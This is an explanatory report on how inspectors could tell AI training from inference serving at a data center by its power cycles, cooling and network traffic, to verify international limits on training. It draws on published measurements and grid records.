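# Telling AI training from inference serving by a data center's power, cooling and network traffic

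## What training and serving do, and where an inspector can measure

Companies that build large AI models use their data centers for two main jobs, training and serving. Training makes a model by processing a huge body of text and other data and adjusting the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output. In serving, also called inference serving, the finished model answers requests from users. Both jobs can run on the same accelerators, the specialized chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic, so an operator can often switch a building from one to the other without moving any hardware. The jobs differ in how the chips draw power, shed heat and exchange data. The question is how well an outside inspector, with meters and network taps but no trusted mechanism on the chips, could use those differences to tell which job is running.

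Telling training from serving matters because some proposed agreements would restrict training but not serving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual steps of arithmetic). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and people could keep using existing models. Under this plan, monitoring chips starts with finding out whether they are training or serving. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also lists unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers as violations that inspectors would need to detect. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*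 (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that training and serving consist of the same basic arithmetic at the level of the chip. The evidence therefore has to come from how that arithmetic is organized.

### One training step

Training repeats a sequence of operations called a training step. In the forward pass, a batch of data runs through the model's layers to produce predictions, and the software measures their error against the correct answers. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which a small change in each parameter would alter the error. In a large run, many copies of the model do this at once on different data. They combine their gradients with an all-reduce, a collective operation that sums values across many chips and gives every chip the result. Finally, the optimizer update changes the parameters.

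Serving has no backward pass and no optimizer update. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by a single Nvidia GPU and found that the optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. They attribute this to memory speed, which limits the update, so the chip draws less current than it does during the forward and backward passes.

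In ordinary synchronous training, each copy of the model must wait for the gradients from all the others before starting the next step, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole run. Because the copies step together, the run has a single cadence, the number of training steps per second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a high-power compute phase that alternates with a low-power communication phase about once a second.

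### One served request

A served request goes through two phases. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic and draws high power for a short time. In decode, they produce the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The chips must fetch the model's weights from memory again for each new token, so memory speed limits how fast they can produce tokens, and the arithmetic units are often underused. To avoid repeating earlier work, the chips store the intermediate results of the conversation in a KV cache. In disaggregated serving, some operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and send the KV cache from one group to the other over the network.

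Serving software processes many requests together because handling them one by one would waste expensive hardware. With continuous batching, it adds new requests and removes finished ones at every decode step. The steps repeat, but the mix of requests keeps changing. Kimpson and colleagues argue that this spreads the power fluctuations over a broad band of frequencies, with no dominant frequency. That seems reasonable, but they assumed it in a simulation and chose the size of the fluctuations themselves, rather than measuring them on a serving cluster.

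### Splitting the work over many chips

A very large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among chips in several ways. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer, so the chips must exchange results constantly. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers, and each group passes its results to the next. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks (the experts), and expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. Training and serving both use these methods, so traffic among the chips holding one copy of a model is weak evidence of either.

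Data parallelism, in which several complete copies of the model work on different data, separates training from serving better. The copies must combine their gradients at every training step, whereas in serving the copies (called replicas) answer different users and have no gradients to combine. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main distinction. They write that efficient serving needs dozens to low hundreds of closely connected chips, while large-scale training links thousands. Serving has to move only tokens between closely connected groups, a tiny amount of data compared with the gradients of a training run.

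An example site makes the scale concrete. It is illustrative and does not describe any real facility:

- 100,000 accelerators at 1 kW each, or 100 MW in total
- one network port per chip, running at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second
- a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, with 1 trillion parameters and 128 chips per copy

The site has room for 781 copies of this model, with 32 chips left over, and each chip in a copy holds about 7.8 billion parameters. Training requires all 781 copies to synchronize their weights at every step, while in serving each copy runs separately. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly half the peak rate of a chip in this class, the whole site would reach the 10^24-operation limit in about five and a half hours. Monthly inspections would therefore be far too infrequent.

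### Measurement points, from the chip outward

An inspector could take readings at eight places, which differ in how much detail the readings preserve and how much the inspector has to trust the operator.

| Measurement point | What it shows | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | Power, temperature, clock speed and data transfer for each chip | The operator, whose software reads the counters |
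| Supply cable | Fast changes in the current that one chip draws | The inspector can own the probe, but needs access to the server |
| Rack | Combined power of the chips, processors, fans and switches in one rack | The inspector can own the meter; the operator runs the room |
| Hall switchboard | Combined power of many racks | The inspector can own the meter; the operator runs the wiring |
| Grid connection | Power that the whole site takes from the grid, cooling included | Usually the utility; the operator controls any generators and batteries behind it |
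| Cooling plant | Heat leaving the chips, which follows power with a delay | The operator, though an inspector can add sensors or use thermal imaging from outside |
| Internal network tap | Amount, timing and pattern of traffic between machines | Both sides, if they vet the device together |
| Link to the outside | Amount and timing of traffic to and from users | The inspector can own the tap; the operator and its carrier run the link |

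Telemetry is the most convenient source, and it may be the best one if the operator is honest, because it covers every chip and several quantities at once. But the operator's software collects the readings, and Gargiulo and Kulp note that such software could report made-up values.

Their alternative is a probe that the inspector owns and clamps around a chip's supply cables. It takes 10 million samples per second, enough to show the chip's moment-to-moment activity in detail. But it responds only to fluctuations faster than about 34 per second, so it cannot measure average power, and a cycle that repeats once a second is far below its range. The inspector would also need physical access, and 100,000 probes to cover every chip at the example site.

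Kimpson and colleagues consider it more realistic to put a facility meter (a power meter at the rack, hall or site input) outside the chips and take about ten readings per second, which is fast enough to follow a one-second cycle. Such a meter measures the combined power of many chips, so a single chip accounts for at most one part in 100,000 of the reading at the example site's grid connection. Equipment between the chips and the meter can also smooth out the fluctuations.

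The most distant place to measure is the grid. Wasil and colleagues discuss using its energy data, which another country might obtain without the operator's cooperation. They suggest converting total energy into a rough count of operations, but concede that such coarse figures may reveal only large violations. A month's electricity bill gives an idea of how hard the site worked, but it can't reliably distinguish training from serving, because a busy service and a training run can consume the same amount of energy.

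### Off-chip sensors and network taps

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for devices of this kind. It draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent layers of verification. Two use devices outside the chips (analog sensors and network taps), one relies on security features built into the chips, and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence).

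The sensors would log quantities such as power, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. Baker and colleagues want them mainly for compute accounting, which means checking that the work an operator declares matches the work its chips did. An inspector could compare the hours that chips were active with the hours the declared work should have taken. The inspector could also estimate the number of operations from the power draw, but this is difficult because a chip's utilization (the share of its peak arithmetic rate that it achieves) can range from below 1% to around 90%, and its relation to power is complicated. A third option is to check whether the pattern of power or traffic over time fits the declared workload, which comes closest to telling training from serving by measurement alone.

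A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole site, but the inspector then has to estimate and subtract the power used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment. Measuring individual chips removes most of the error from those estimates, but may require redesigning servers and installing thousands of devices. Baker and colleagues suggest one sensor per rack for those who can accept larger errors.

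Network taps would copy a random sample of the data that moves between machines. Tapping the links between chips inside a server would be very difficult, because they carry terabytes per second over proprietary hardware. Links between servers carry on the order of 100 gigabytes per second and have more open designs, but a tap there would miss traffic that stays inside a server. Storage is a problem in either place. At the example site, ports running at full speed would together produce 5,000 terabytes of data per second.

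Baker and colleagues want to show that a cluster ran only the code its operator declared, and they call the analysis this requires an unsolved problem. The inspector has the narrower question of whether a cluster is training or serving, and answering it may require only the amount, timing and direction of traffic. These take little storage to record, and ordinary encryption leaves them visible.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps at the site's boundary, on every data-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world, using passive splitters on the optical fibers. The taps would compute hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the traffic so that an auditor could later demand the matching data. They are meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, but a tap in the same position could also measure user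 traffic.

Even though these devices sit outside the chip, the inspector still has to know that nobody has tampered with them, and the operator has to know that they are not spying tools. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that both sides examine, tamper-evident cases, and logs that inspectors read on site under supervision.

### Which differences to look for

An early list of indicators comes from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, who wanted cloud companies to recognize large training runs among their customers' workloads. They expected a frontier training run in 2024 to have four distinguishing features:

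- tens of thousands of accelerators
- fairly constant utilization over time
- communication within and between servers that follows the patterns of the various kinds of parallelism
- little traffic to or from outside networks such as the internet

In six interviews, cloud providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect this kind of information already. The list gives the signatures the researchers expected, though, and they warned that these would shift as algorithms and hardware changed.

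The number of chips helps a cloud company identify training, because most of its customers rent far fewer chips than a large training run uses. It helps an inspector much less at the example site, where 781 replicas would occupy the same 100,000 chips as one training run. The inspector could still look for the other features with the meters and taps described above.

Scher and Thiergart drew up a longer table, under a heading that calls the differences "speculative". These are its entries, with the feasibility ratings and development times that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives for each:

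| Measure | Expected difference | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network bandwidth between servers | Training needs far more between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Chip utilization | Serving may fluctuate between prefill and decode | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Power draw | Stands in for utilization | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Network bandwidth within servers | May reveal the kind of parallelism, but both jobs use it | Medium | Under 1 year |
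| Direction of data flow between chips | Only training sends gradients backward through the model | Medium | Under 2 years |
| Changes to weights in memory | Training rewrites them repeatedly | Medium | Under 3 years |
| Simultaneous changes across many chips | Training starts and saves its progress on all chips together | Low | Under 1 year |
| Number of chips in one workload | Training uses thousands for many days | Low | Under 1 year |
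| Numerical precision | No reliable difference | Low | Under 1 year |

"High" means that the authors know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means that some innovation is necessary, but that fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. "Low" means that the project is very difficult technically or close to hopeless politically. These ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, and the authors have low confidence in most of the estimates.

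The ratings also assume a state that is determined to hide its training, and Scher and Thiergart expect such a state could disguise many of these measures at modest cost. This is why counting chips and noticing that thousands of them changed their power draw at the same moment both rate "Low", even though both are easy. Those two ratings are probably too pessimistic for an operator with nothing to hide.

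The top rating for bandwidth between servers applies to a proposal to limit that bandwidth, not just monitor it. Scher and Thiergart would arrange chips in pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones outside that could carry tokens but not gradients. A pod of that size could hold exactly one copy of the example model. The limit would allow text serving but make it impractical for the pod to join a large training run. It could also interfere with serving images or video, and better methods of distributed training might make it less effective.

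Scher and Thiergart also propose calibrating the measurements at each site. An inspector would get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips are serving a particular model, and record their power draw and network activity. After that, the inspector would need only the meters, and would ask to see the code again if the readings moved too far from the recorded pattern. They rate this "High" as well and estimate that it would take under two years to develop, but they do not know how stable such patterns would be over time.

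## The repeating power cycle of a large training run

During a training run, power demand rises and falls once per training step on thousands of chips at nearly the same moment. Because the chips are synchronized this closely, the cycle can be detected in the total power measured at the grid connection, without separate readings for each chip.

### Why the chips move together

While a chip runs the forward and backward passes, its arithmetic units are busy and it draws close to its thermal design power, roughly the most it can sustain. When it finishes, its power drops and stays low until the all-reduce is over. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that power can then fall close to the level of an idle chip. It attributes the drop to the end of the computation, which leaves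 the arithmetic units with no work, rather than to the start of the communication.

The all-reduce also keeps the chips synchronized. Faster chips wait for the slowest one at every step, so small timing differences don't build up.

Choukse and colleagues published power readings from a large production job on racks of Nvidia H100 accelerators. Over about 200 seconds, the power drops repeatedly, and most of the fluctuation lies between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second). They report that the time between drops ranges from one second to tens of seconds, depending on the scale of the job. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) contains a smaller example, from eight servers that trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Power dropped on all eight together at regular intervals, though it sometimes dipped on a single server, probably while that server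 waited for data from the others.

Some training methods let the copies run out of step, which would avoid the cycle, but Choukse and colleagues note that they have drawbacks for accuracy and convergence.

### A two-phase model

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, wanted to know whether AI data centers could set a power grid swinging. They had no public measurements from the newest facilities to feed into their grid simulation, so they built a simple model of the load. Each training step has a high-power phase and a low-power phase:

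- Duration of a step: T = 1 / (f × (1 + ξ))
- Power while computing: P × (1 + a + noise)
- Power while communicating: P × (1 − b + noise)

Here f is the cadence, which stays fixed for the whole run, and P is the normal power while computing. The chips compute for a share r of the step and communicate for the rest. The model draws new random values of ξ, r, a and b for every step, so no two steps are quite alike. It treats fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) in the same way, with different numbers:

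| Quantity | Training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence, f | 0.5 to 1.5 Hz | 0.3 to 0.7 Hz |
| Share of the step spent computing, r | 55 to 80% | 70 to 90% |
| Average drop while communicating, b | 30% | 80% |
| Random variation in cadence between steps, ξ (standard deviation) | 10% | 10% |
| Random variation in the power level of each phase (standard deviation) | 5% | 3% |

In this model, the power cycle of a typical training run repeats once per second (1 Hz). The run draws full power for about 0.7 seconds and 70% of full power for the other 0.3 seconds. At the example site, which has 100 MW of accelerators, the 30% drop is 30 MW.

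These numbers are educated guesses. Ko and Zhu took the cadence from grid monitoring reports that linked AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz, and the 30% from earlier research. Their simulated curves resembled published ones, and researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta told them the behavior matched their experience. This evidence supports the shape of the cycle more than the exact values. Kimpson and colleagues reused the same parameters for their simulated training runs, so their results don't independently support these values.

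Ko and Zhu also left serving out of the model because they assumed it was small and intermittent and ran on separate low-power hardware. That assumption doesn't hold at the example site, where serving would use the same 100,000 chips.

The 30% drop is at the low end of what other researchers report. *EasyRider* (2026) reports drops of 80 to 95% within a fraction of a second for large clusters of modern accelerators. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) uses a load that alternates between 50 and 100% of its rated power, and cites reports of loads that vary between 10 and 100%. At the example site, these estimates would put the swing between 30 and 95 MW.

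Some of the disagreement may come from where people measure. According to Choukse and colleagues, GPUs account for somewhat more than half of the power provisioned for a server, and the other parts' power use need not drop with theirs. In Ko and Zhu's own grid simulation, the fluctuating AI load makes up only a fifth of a 1 GW facility, so a 30% drop in that load lowers the facility's total draw by about 60 MW, or 6%.

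### A line in the spectrum

A regular cycle can be hard to spot in a noisy power reading, so engineers compute the reading's spectrum, which splits it into sine waves of different frequencies and gives the strength of each. A cycle that repeats at a steady rate shows up as a narrow peak, called a spectral line, while random fluctuations spread over many frequencies. Similarly, a steady whistle makes a line in the spectrum of a sound recording, but rushing water does not.

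Because the training cycle is closer to a square wave than a smooth sine wave, it makes several lines: one at the cadence and others, called harmonics, at two, three or more times the cadence. Krajacic and colleagues give a formula for their size. If S is the difference between high and low power, the line at h times the cadence has an amplitude of

(2S / hπ) × |sin(hπr)|

With a 30 MW swing and 80% of the step spent computing, the first three lines have amplitudes of about 11, 9 and 6 MW, and the fifth disappears. The first line peaks at 19 MW when the chips spend half the step computing and half communicating. A longer wait for the network can therefore make a run easier to detect, even if power falls no lower.

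Longer observation also helps. A five-minute recording can separate frequencies about 0.003 Hz apart, so the random background spreads across many narrow frequency bands while a perfectly regular cycle stays in one.

Real cycles aren't perfectly regular. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a 10% random variation from step to step widens the line to about 6% of the cadence but leaves its center in place. Slower changes also move the center. Overheating chips, busy processors and congested network links can cut a run's speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours, and daily temperature changes shift it by another 1 to 2%. This drift causes much of the difficulty in detection. Ko and Zhu's model doesn't include it, so Kimpson and colleagues added it.

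### Why synchronized chips stand out

Suppose there are N chips, and the power of each one fluctuates around its average with standard deviation σ, a measure of the typical size of a fluctuation. Let ρ be the correlation between any two chips, which is 1 if they move in perfect step and 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. The variance of the total power (the square of its standard deviation) is then

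Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

The first term comes from the individual chips and the second from all the pairs. If ρ is 1, the sum is N²σ², so the total fluctuates by Nσ. If ρ is 0, the second term is zero and the total fluctuates by only √N × σ, because at any moment some chips draw more power than average while others draw less.

A chip that draws 1,000 W 80% of the time and 700 W the other 20% has a standard deviation in power of 120 W. If 100,000 of these chips run in step, their total power swings by 30 MW from top to bottom, with a standard deviation of 12 MW. If they run independently, the standard deviation of the total is about 38 kW, which is 316 times smaller.

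That comparison overstates how much more training fluctuates than serving, because the 128 chips in each serving replica work together and only the replicas are independent. If each of the site's 781 replicas fluctuated as strongly as a training run in proportion to its size, their total power would have a standard deviation of about 0.43 MW, 28 times smaller than training's. Kimpson and colleagues simulated serving as a single instance with large fluctuations, and point out that the combined fluctuations of independent replicas would grow only as the square root of their number. Serving was therefore harder to tell from training by its fluctuations in their test than it would be at a large site.

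This calculation depends heavily on the replicas being independent. A correlation of 1% between them would triple the fluctuation to about 1.3 MW, and a surge of users could raise the power draw of all of them at once. But a surge doesn't repeat every few seconds, so it wouldn't produce a line like the one from training.

Chips don't need to be perfectly synchronized for a training run to produce a repeating power cycle. If their timing varies by a tenth of a second (standard deviation), a nine-second cycle loses less than 1% of the amplitude at its main frequency, while a one-second cycle loses about 18%.

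The same averaging occurs in older data centers. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) explains that conventional facilities run many independent tasks whose power fluctuations tend to cancel, while fluctuations in training happen in step and add up. *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (Uptime Intelligence, 2026) states that serving does not create electrical patterns like those of training. Krajacic and colleagues are more cautious, and expect serving to use smaller groups of synchronized servers and therefore to produce smaller power swings.

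Two training runs at one site would usually have different cadences and produce separate lines in the power spectrum. If their cadences matched, their power swings could add or cancel, depending on their timing. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) examines one way separate jobs might synchronize, through a shared power cap that slows chips down when the total load is high.

### How long one step takes

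How often the cycle repeats depends mostly on how much arithmetic each training step requires. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For the example model, with 1 trillion parameters, that is 6 × 10^12 operations per token.

Suppose each step uses a batch of 60 million tokens, or about 77,000 for each of the 781 copies. The chips perform 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second while they compute, but they compute for only 80% of the step, so they average 4 × 10^14. The duration of a step is then

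60 million × 6 × 10^12 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 9 seconds

This is a cadence of about 0.11 Hz, with 7.2 seconds of computing and 1.8 seconds of communication. (At this average rate, the site would reach the 10^24-operation limit in about seven hours, rather than the five and a half it would take without any waiting.)

Fairly ordinary changes to the run move the cadence a long way. The table assumes that power always drops by 30% during communication:

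| Training run | Computing | Communicating | Cadence | Amplitude of the first line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example run | 7.2 s | 1.8 s | 0.11 Hz | 11 MW |
| Batch twice as large | 14.4 s | 1.8 s | 0.06 Hz | 7 MW |
| Batch half as large | 3.6 s | 1.8 s | 0.19 Hz | 17 MW |
| Model a tenth of the size, still on 128 chips per copy | 0.72 s | 0.18 s | 1.1 Hz | 11 MW |
| Mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its parameters per token | 0.72 s | 1.8 s | 0.40 Hz | 15 MW |
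| Two-thirds of the communication overlaps with computing | 7.2 s | 0.6 s | 0.13 Hz | 5 MW |

A larger batch requires more computation but no more communication, because the gradient has one number per parameter however many tokens went into it. A smaller model reduces both. The mixture-of-experts model does much less arithmetic per token but still exchanges gradients for all its parameters. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that mixture-of-experts runs can spend more than half of each step communicating.

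The backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layers first, so the chips can send those while they compute the rest. This overlap shortens the wait and weakens the line. Choukse and colleagues write that most data-parallel training still has a significant synchronization phase at the end of each step. Gargiulo and Kulp measured on a single GPU that the optimizer update also draws less current than the forward and backward passes, so some rhythm would probably remain even if an operator hid all the communication.

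An operator can also have innocent reasons to change the cadence. Chaudhary and colleagues propose choosing a step duration that avoids the grid's natural frequencies, either by adjusting the batch size or by using gradient accumulation, in which the chips add up the gradients from several smaller batches before exchanging them. In their test case, with a resonance at 0.6 Hz, moving the step duration less than one second away from the resonant value made the disturbance 7.4 times smaller without any new hardware.

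An inspector therefore shouldn't expect one standard frequency. The range in Ko and Zhu's model, 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, would exclude most of the runs in the table. Chatterjee and colleagues give a lower range for the step cycle, 0.1 to 1 Hz, and Krajacic and colleagues cite 0.05 to 1 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues search between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, which would miss the main line of the example run but include its third harmonic, at 0.33 Hz. The run with the doubled batch would be below 0.1 Hz. Chaudhary and colleagues place the fluctuations of cooling equipment in that range too, so a search there could confuse the two.

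Chatterjee and colleagues also expect faster power variations, at 5 to 59 Hz, within the computing phase. Tracking these requires at least two readings per cycle, so a meter that takes ten readings per second is too slow.

### What grid operators have seen

Public records of the cycle across a whole facility are scarce. In an early account, its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta described how tens of thousands of GPUs could change their power at the same time, for example while waiting for a collective operation or a checkpoint, and move the data center's consumption by tens of megawatts. That is plausible for a cluster of this size. Chaudhary and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 667 W per H100, measured from the grid side, so a swing of 20 MW requires at least 30,000 of them.

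Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues (2026) estimate that training causes power swings of tens of megawatts to more than 100 MW in *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads*, a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group. They take this range from a 2025 white paper by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. Chatterjee and colleagues also reproduce a load profile from that white paper, showing slow and fast cycles at a real AI data center, so these reports are less independent than they look. In *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), NERC warns of swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts within seconds or minutes, but that covers any fast change in a large load, including a facility's sudden disconnection.

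The most detailed public record comes from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, by Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, describes a line outage in July 2025 that left a group of substations dependent on one remaining line. Power on that line swung by 10 to 15 MW and set off overload alarms, and the swings at first looked like grid instability. Engineers found that they repeated at 0.40 Hz, with harmonics, and traced them to a 100 MW data center. The cycle had been present before the outage, which only forced all of it onto one line.

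The data cover about a year, starting when the site first received power in June 2024. The load cycled at 0.7 Hz only during the first summer. The 0.4 Hz cycle appeared nearly a year later. The most common cycle was at 0.2 Hz, and its frequency varied in late 2024 but was steady in 2025. Each pattern lasted at least several days.

AI training is probably the best guess for what produced this record, but an inspector would need network data or the operator's records to confirm it. Mishra and colleagues mention training as background but do not identify what the data center was running. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) uses the record to illustrate the power swings of AI training, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A new training run or a new batch size could explain why the frequency changed and then held for days, and one of the runs in the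 table above happens to cycle at 0.40 Hz. The frequencies also lie above the range that Chaudhary and colleagues give for cooling and below the one they give for power converters (over 10 Hz). This suggests that the computers caused the swings, but any large job that alternates between working and waiting could produce the same pattern.

Although the workload is unknown, the record shows that equipment outside a data center can detect a cycle of 10 to 15 MW in normal operation and trace it to its source. Scher and Thiergart proposed calibrating measurements at each site, but they did not know how stable the patterns would be. At this site, the pattern changed several times in a year.

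Other oscillations were unrelated to training. Dominion also recorded one at about 14.7 Hz in an area with many data centers, and Cheerla reports that the facility's owner confirmed it came from the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies, the battery systems that protect servers from outages. In Texas in October 2024, the source was a cryptocurrency mine. Chatterjee and colleagues explain that a grid instrument reporting 30 times per second showed a 25 MW oscillation at 7.5 Hz, while a faster recorder at the same place found 50 MW at 23 Hz. The slower instrument reported too rarely to follow the oscillation, so it showed the wrong frequency. An inspector who takes ten readings per second could be misled in the same way. Unless the meter averages the power between readings, an oscillation at 9.5 Hz would appear at 0.5 Hz, a frequency that a training run might produce.

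Grid companies have started to propose limits on these swings. Chatterjee and colleagues describe two such proposals. The American Transmission Company's would cap oscillations above 0.1 Hz at 25 MW from peak to trough, and the Texas grid operator's would limit repeated changes of more than 10 MW within five seconds. The example run would break both limits. Under such rules, a data center operator would have to shrink the swings with batteries or software, even if it were not trying to hide anything from an inspector.

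## How steady each workload is, in power and in cooling

A large training run's power rises and falls every few seconds, but its average can stay level for weeks. A large serving fleet's power changes little from second to second, but it varies with user demand over the day and the week. An inspector who records power for long enough can look for both patterns, although ordinary operating choices can make either one less clear.

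### One serving replica over a few seconds

A replica's power depends on the work its requests require at that moment. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reports that a GPU draws 80 to 90% of its thermal design power during prefill and 40 to 60% during decode. With continuous batching, the prefill of one request usually overlaps with the decode of others, so the replica's power passes through many levels in between. The changes are easiest to see in light traffic. When a small Llama model on H100s received one request every four seconds, power jumped when a request arrived, stayed level during decode, and dropped when a request finished.

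Inference power is steadier under heavier traffic because the server has fewer idle gaps between requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports power readings taken every 0.1 seconds from a server with four H100s running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In online serving, where requests keep arriving, power leveled off near 2.8 kW at 25 requests per second, with occasional sudden drops. (The server's GPUs and processors are rated at 3.52 kW together and draw about 0.42 kW when idle.) In offline inference, the server received all its requests at once. Power rose almost immediately, then held or declined until the work ran out 10 to 85 seconds later. With about 325 requests or more, power also reached 2.8 kW, so you can't tell a busy online service from offline work by average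 power.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) compiled a much larger set of recordings in *LLM-PowerTrace*, with 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs at ten readings per second. They changed one setting at a time. Raising the number of requests in progress from 1 to 256 cut the energy per output token by a factor of 17 to 72, because the chip fetches the model's weights once for the whole batch. Average power rose only from 373 to 573 W per GPU, so power is a poor guide to how many users a replica has.

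Request timing affected the recordings more than any other setting. Wang and colleagues replayed two stretches of real traffic on a pair of H200 GPUs. Steady traffic kept both GPUs near their power limits, and 99% of one-second changes in power were smaller than 35 W. Under bursty traffic, the pair's combined power swung between about 280 and 1,100 W, and the 99th percentile of one-second changes rose to 738 W. Long prompts also kept power very steady during serving. GPUs processing 2,048-token prompts drew more than 681 W, close to their 700 W limit, 95% of the time.

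Some of the serving recordings have a rhythm that looks a little like training. In one standard test, 32 requests start together and all receive 512-token answers, so they finish together and 32 new ones replace them. Power dips or spikes at each changeover. For a 32-billion-parameter model on two H200s, this happened every 6.5 seconds, which could easily be the length of a training step. The rhythm depends on answers being the same length, but real answers vary. It also comes from a single replica, and other replicas would change over at other times.

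Much serving software now uses chunked prefill, which splits a long prompt into pieces and processes them between decode steps so that other users don't have to wait. As a side effect, power draw has become smoother. In *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on a consumer GPU. Under heavy load, splitting prompts into small pieces cut the average rate at which power changed by about 35%. Peak power hardly changed, and the chip spent 60% of the time near its power ceiling, up from 44%.

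Disaggregated serving could make power draw even flatter in parts of a site. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes decode power as flat and reports that decode chips running mixture-of-experts models stay below their power ceiling. A rack that only runs decode might therefore draw much steadier power than a training rack over seconds and minutes.

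### How much smoother a fleet is than a replica

Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2023), in *POLCA*, gave early evidence from a large cloud provider's production clusters that the fluctuations of separate replicas tend to cancel. The power spike from a prompt generally lasted less than a second, and the spikes on different replicas didn't line up. They measured whole rows of racks and expressed the results as shares of the power that the provider had set aside for them:

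| | Training | Interactive serving |
|---|---|---|
| Highest power | 97% | 79% |
| Largest jump within 2 seconds | 37.5% | 9% |
| Largest jump within 40 seconds | Not given | 11.8% |
| Pattern over time | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with small short-term changes |

The serving cluster's power draw changed barely more over 40 seconds than over two, so its quick fluctuations mostly didn't build up into larger ones. These figures come from one provider in 2023, and the exact percentages have probably shifted since. *Lit Silicon* (2025) still describes the same contrast, with training using nearly all of its provisioned power, with large swings, and inference leaving more of it unused.

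During training, fluctuations in the power of individual servers add up. When Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers, the standard deviation of total power grew in proportion to the number of servers. But the measurement covers the whole session, including about three minutes when every server was starting up at once, so the training cycle doesn't account for all of the variation.

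Li and colleagues tested how much a serving fleet's steady power draw depends on its servers varying independently. They simulated a fleet of 10,000 servers from 100 recordings of a single GPU's power, each shifted by a random amount of time. Then they gave some of the servers the same recording at the same moment. Synchronizing 1% of the servers doubled the fastest changes in the fleet's power, synchronizing 5% multiplied them by 8, and synchronizing all of them multiplied them by about 158. Surges in traffic can synchronize servers, and so can software that shifts many users from one group of servers to another after a failure.

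Wilkins and colleagues simulated a day at a facility with 240 servers, using request traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, to see how much power use smooths out across a site. The standard deviation of power was 58% of the average for a single server and 13% for the site. If the servers' power use had varied independently, the site figure would have been about 4%. Most of the remaining variation probably came from the daily rise and fall in traffic, which affected all the servers together.

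### Days and weeks

Researchers have published several long records of requests to language models. Vercellino and colleagues list one from Azure that covers nine days and more than 44 million requests, and another, BurstGPT, that covers 213 days and more than 10 million requests to a regional service. These records show when people use the services but contain no power readings, so researchers have to model the power use.

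In Wilkins and colleagues' simulated day, the site drew 0.63 MW on average and 0.75 MW at its afternoon peak, and its power changed by at most 0.11 MW in 15 minutes. These figures understate the demand cycle because about 0.31 MW of the load was fixed. The model adds a constant 1 kW per server for equipment other than GPUs, then multiplies the total by 1.3 for cooling and electrical losses. The GPUs' contribution peaked at roughly 1.4 times its average.

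Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at a 1 MW serving site. The simulated load rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m., and was higher on weekdays than at weekends. They also took their traffic from Azure, so the two simulations aren't independent evidence about how people use AI. Patel and colleagues provide better support for the daily cycle because they saw it in the measured power of a production serving cluster. Their study used six weeks of the cluster's power readings.

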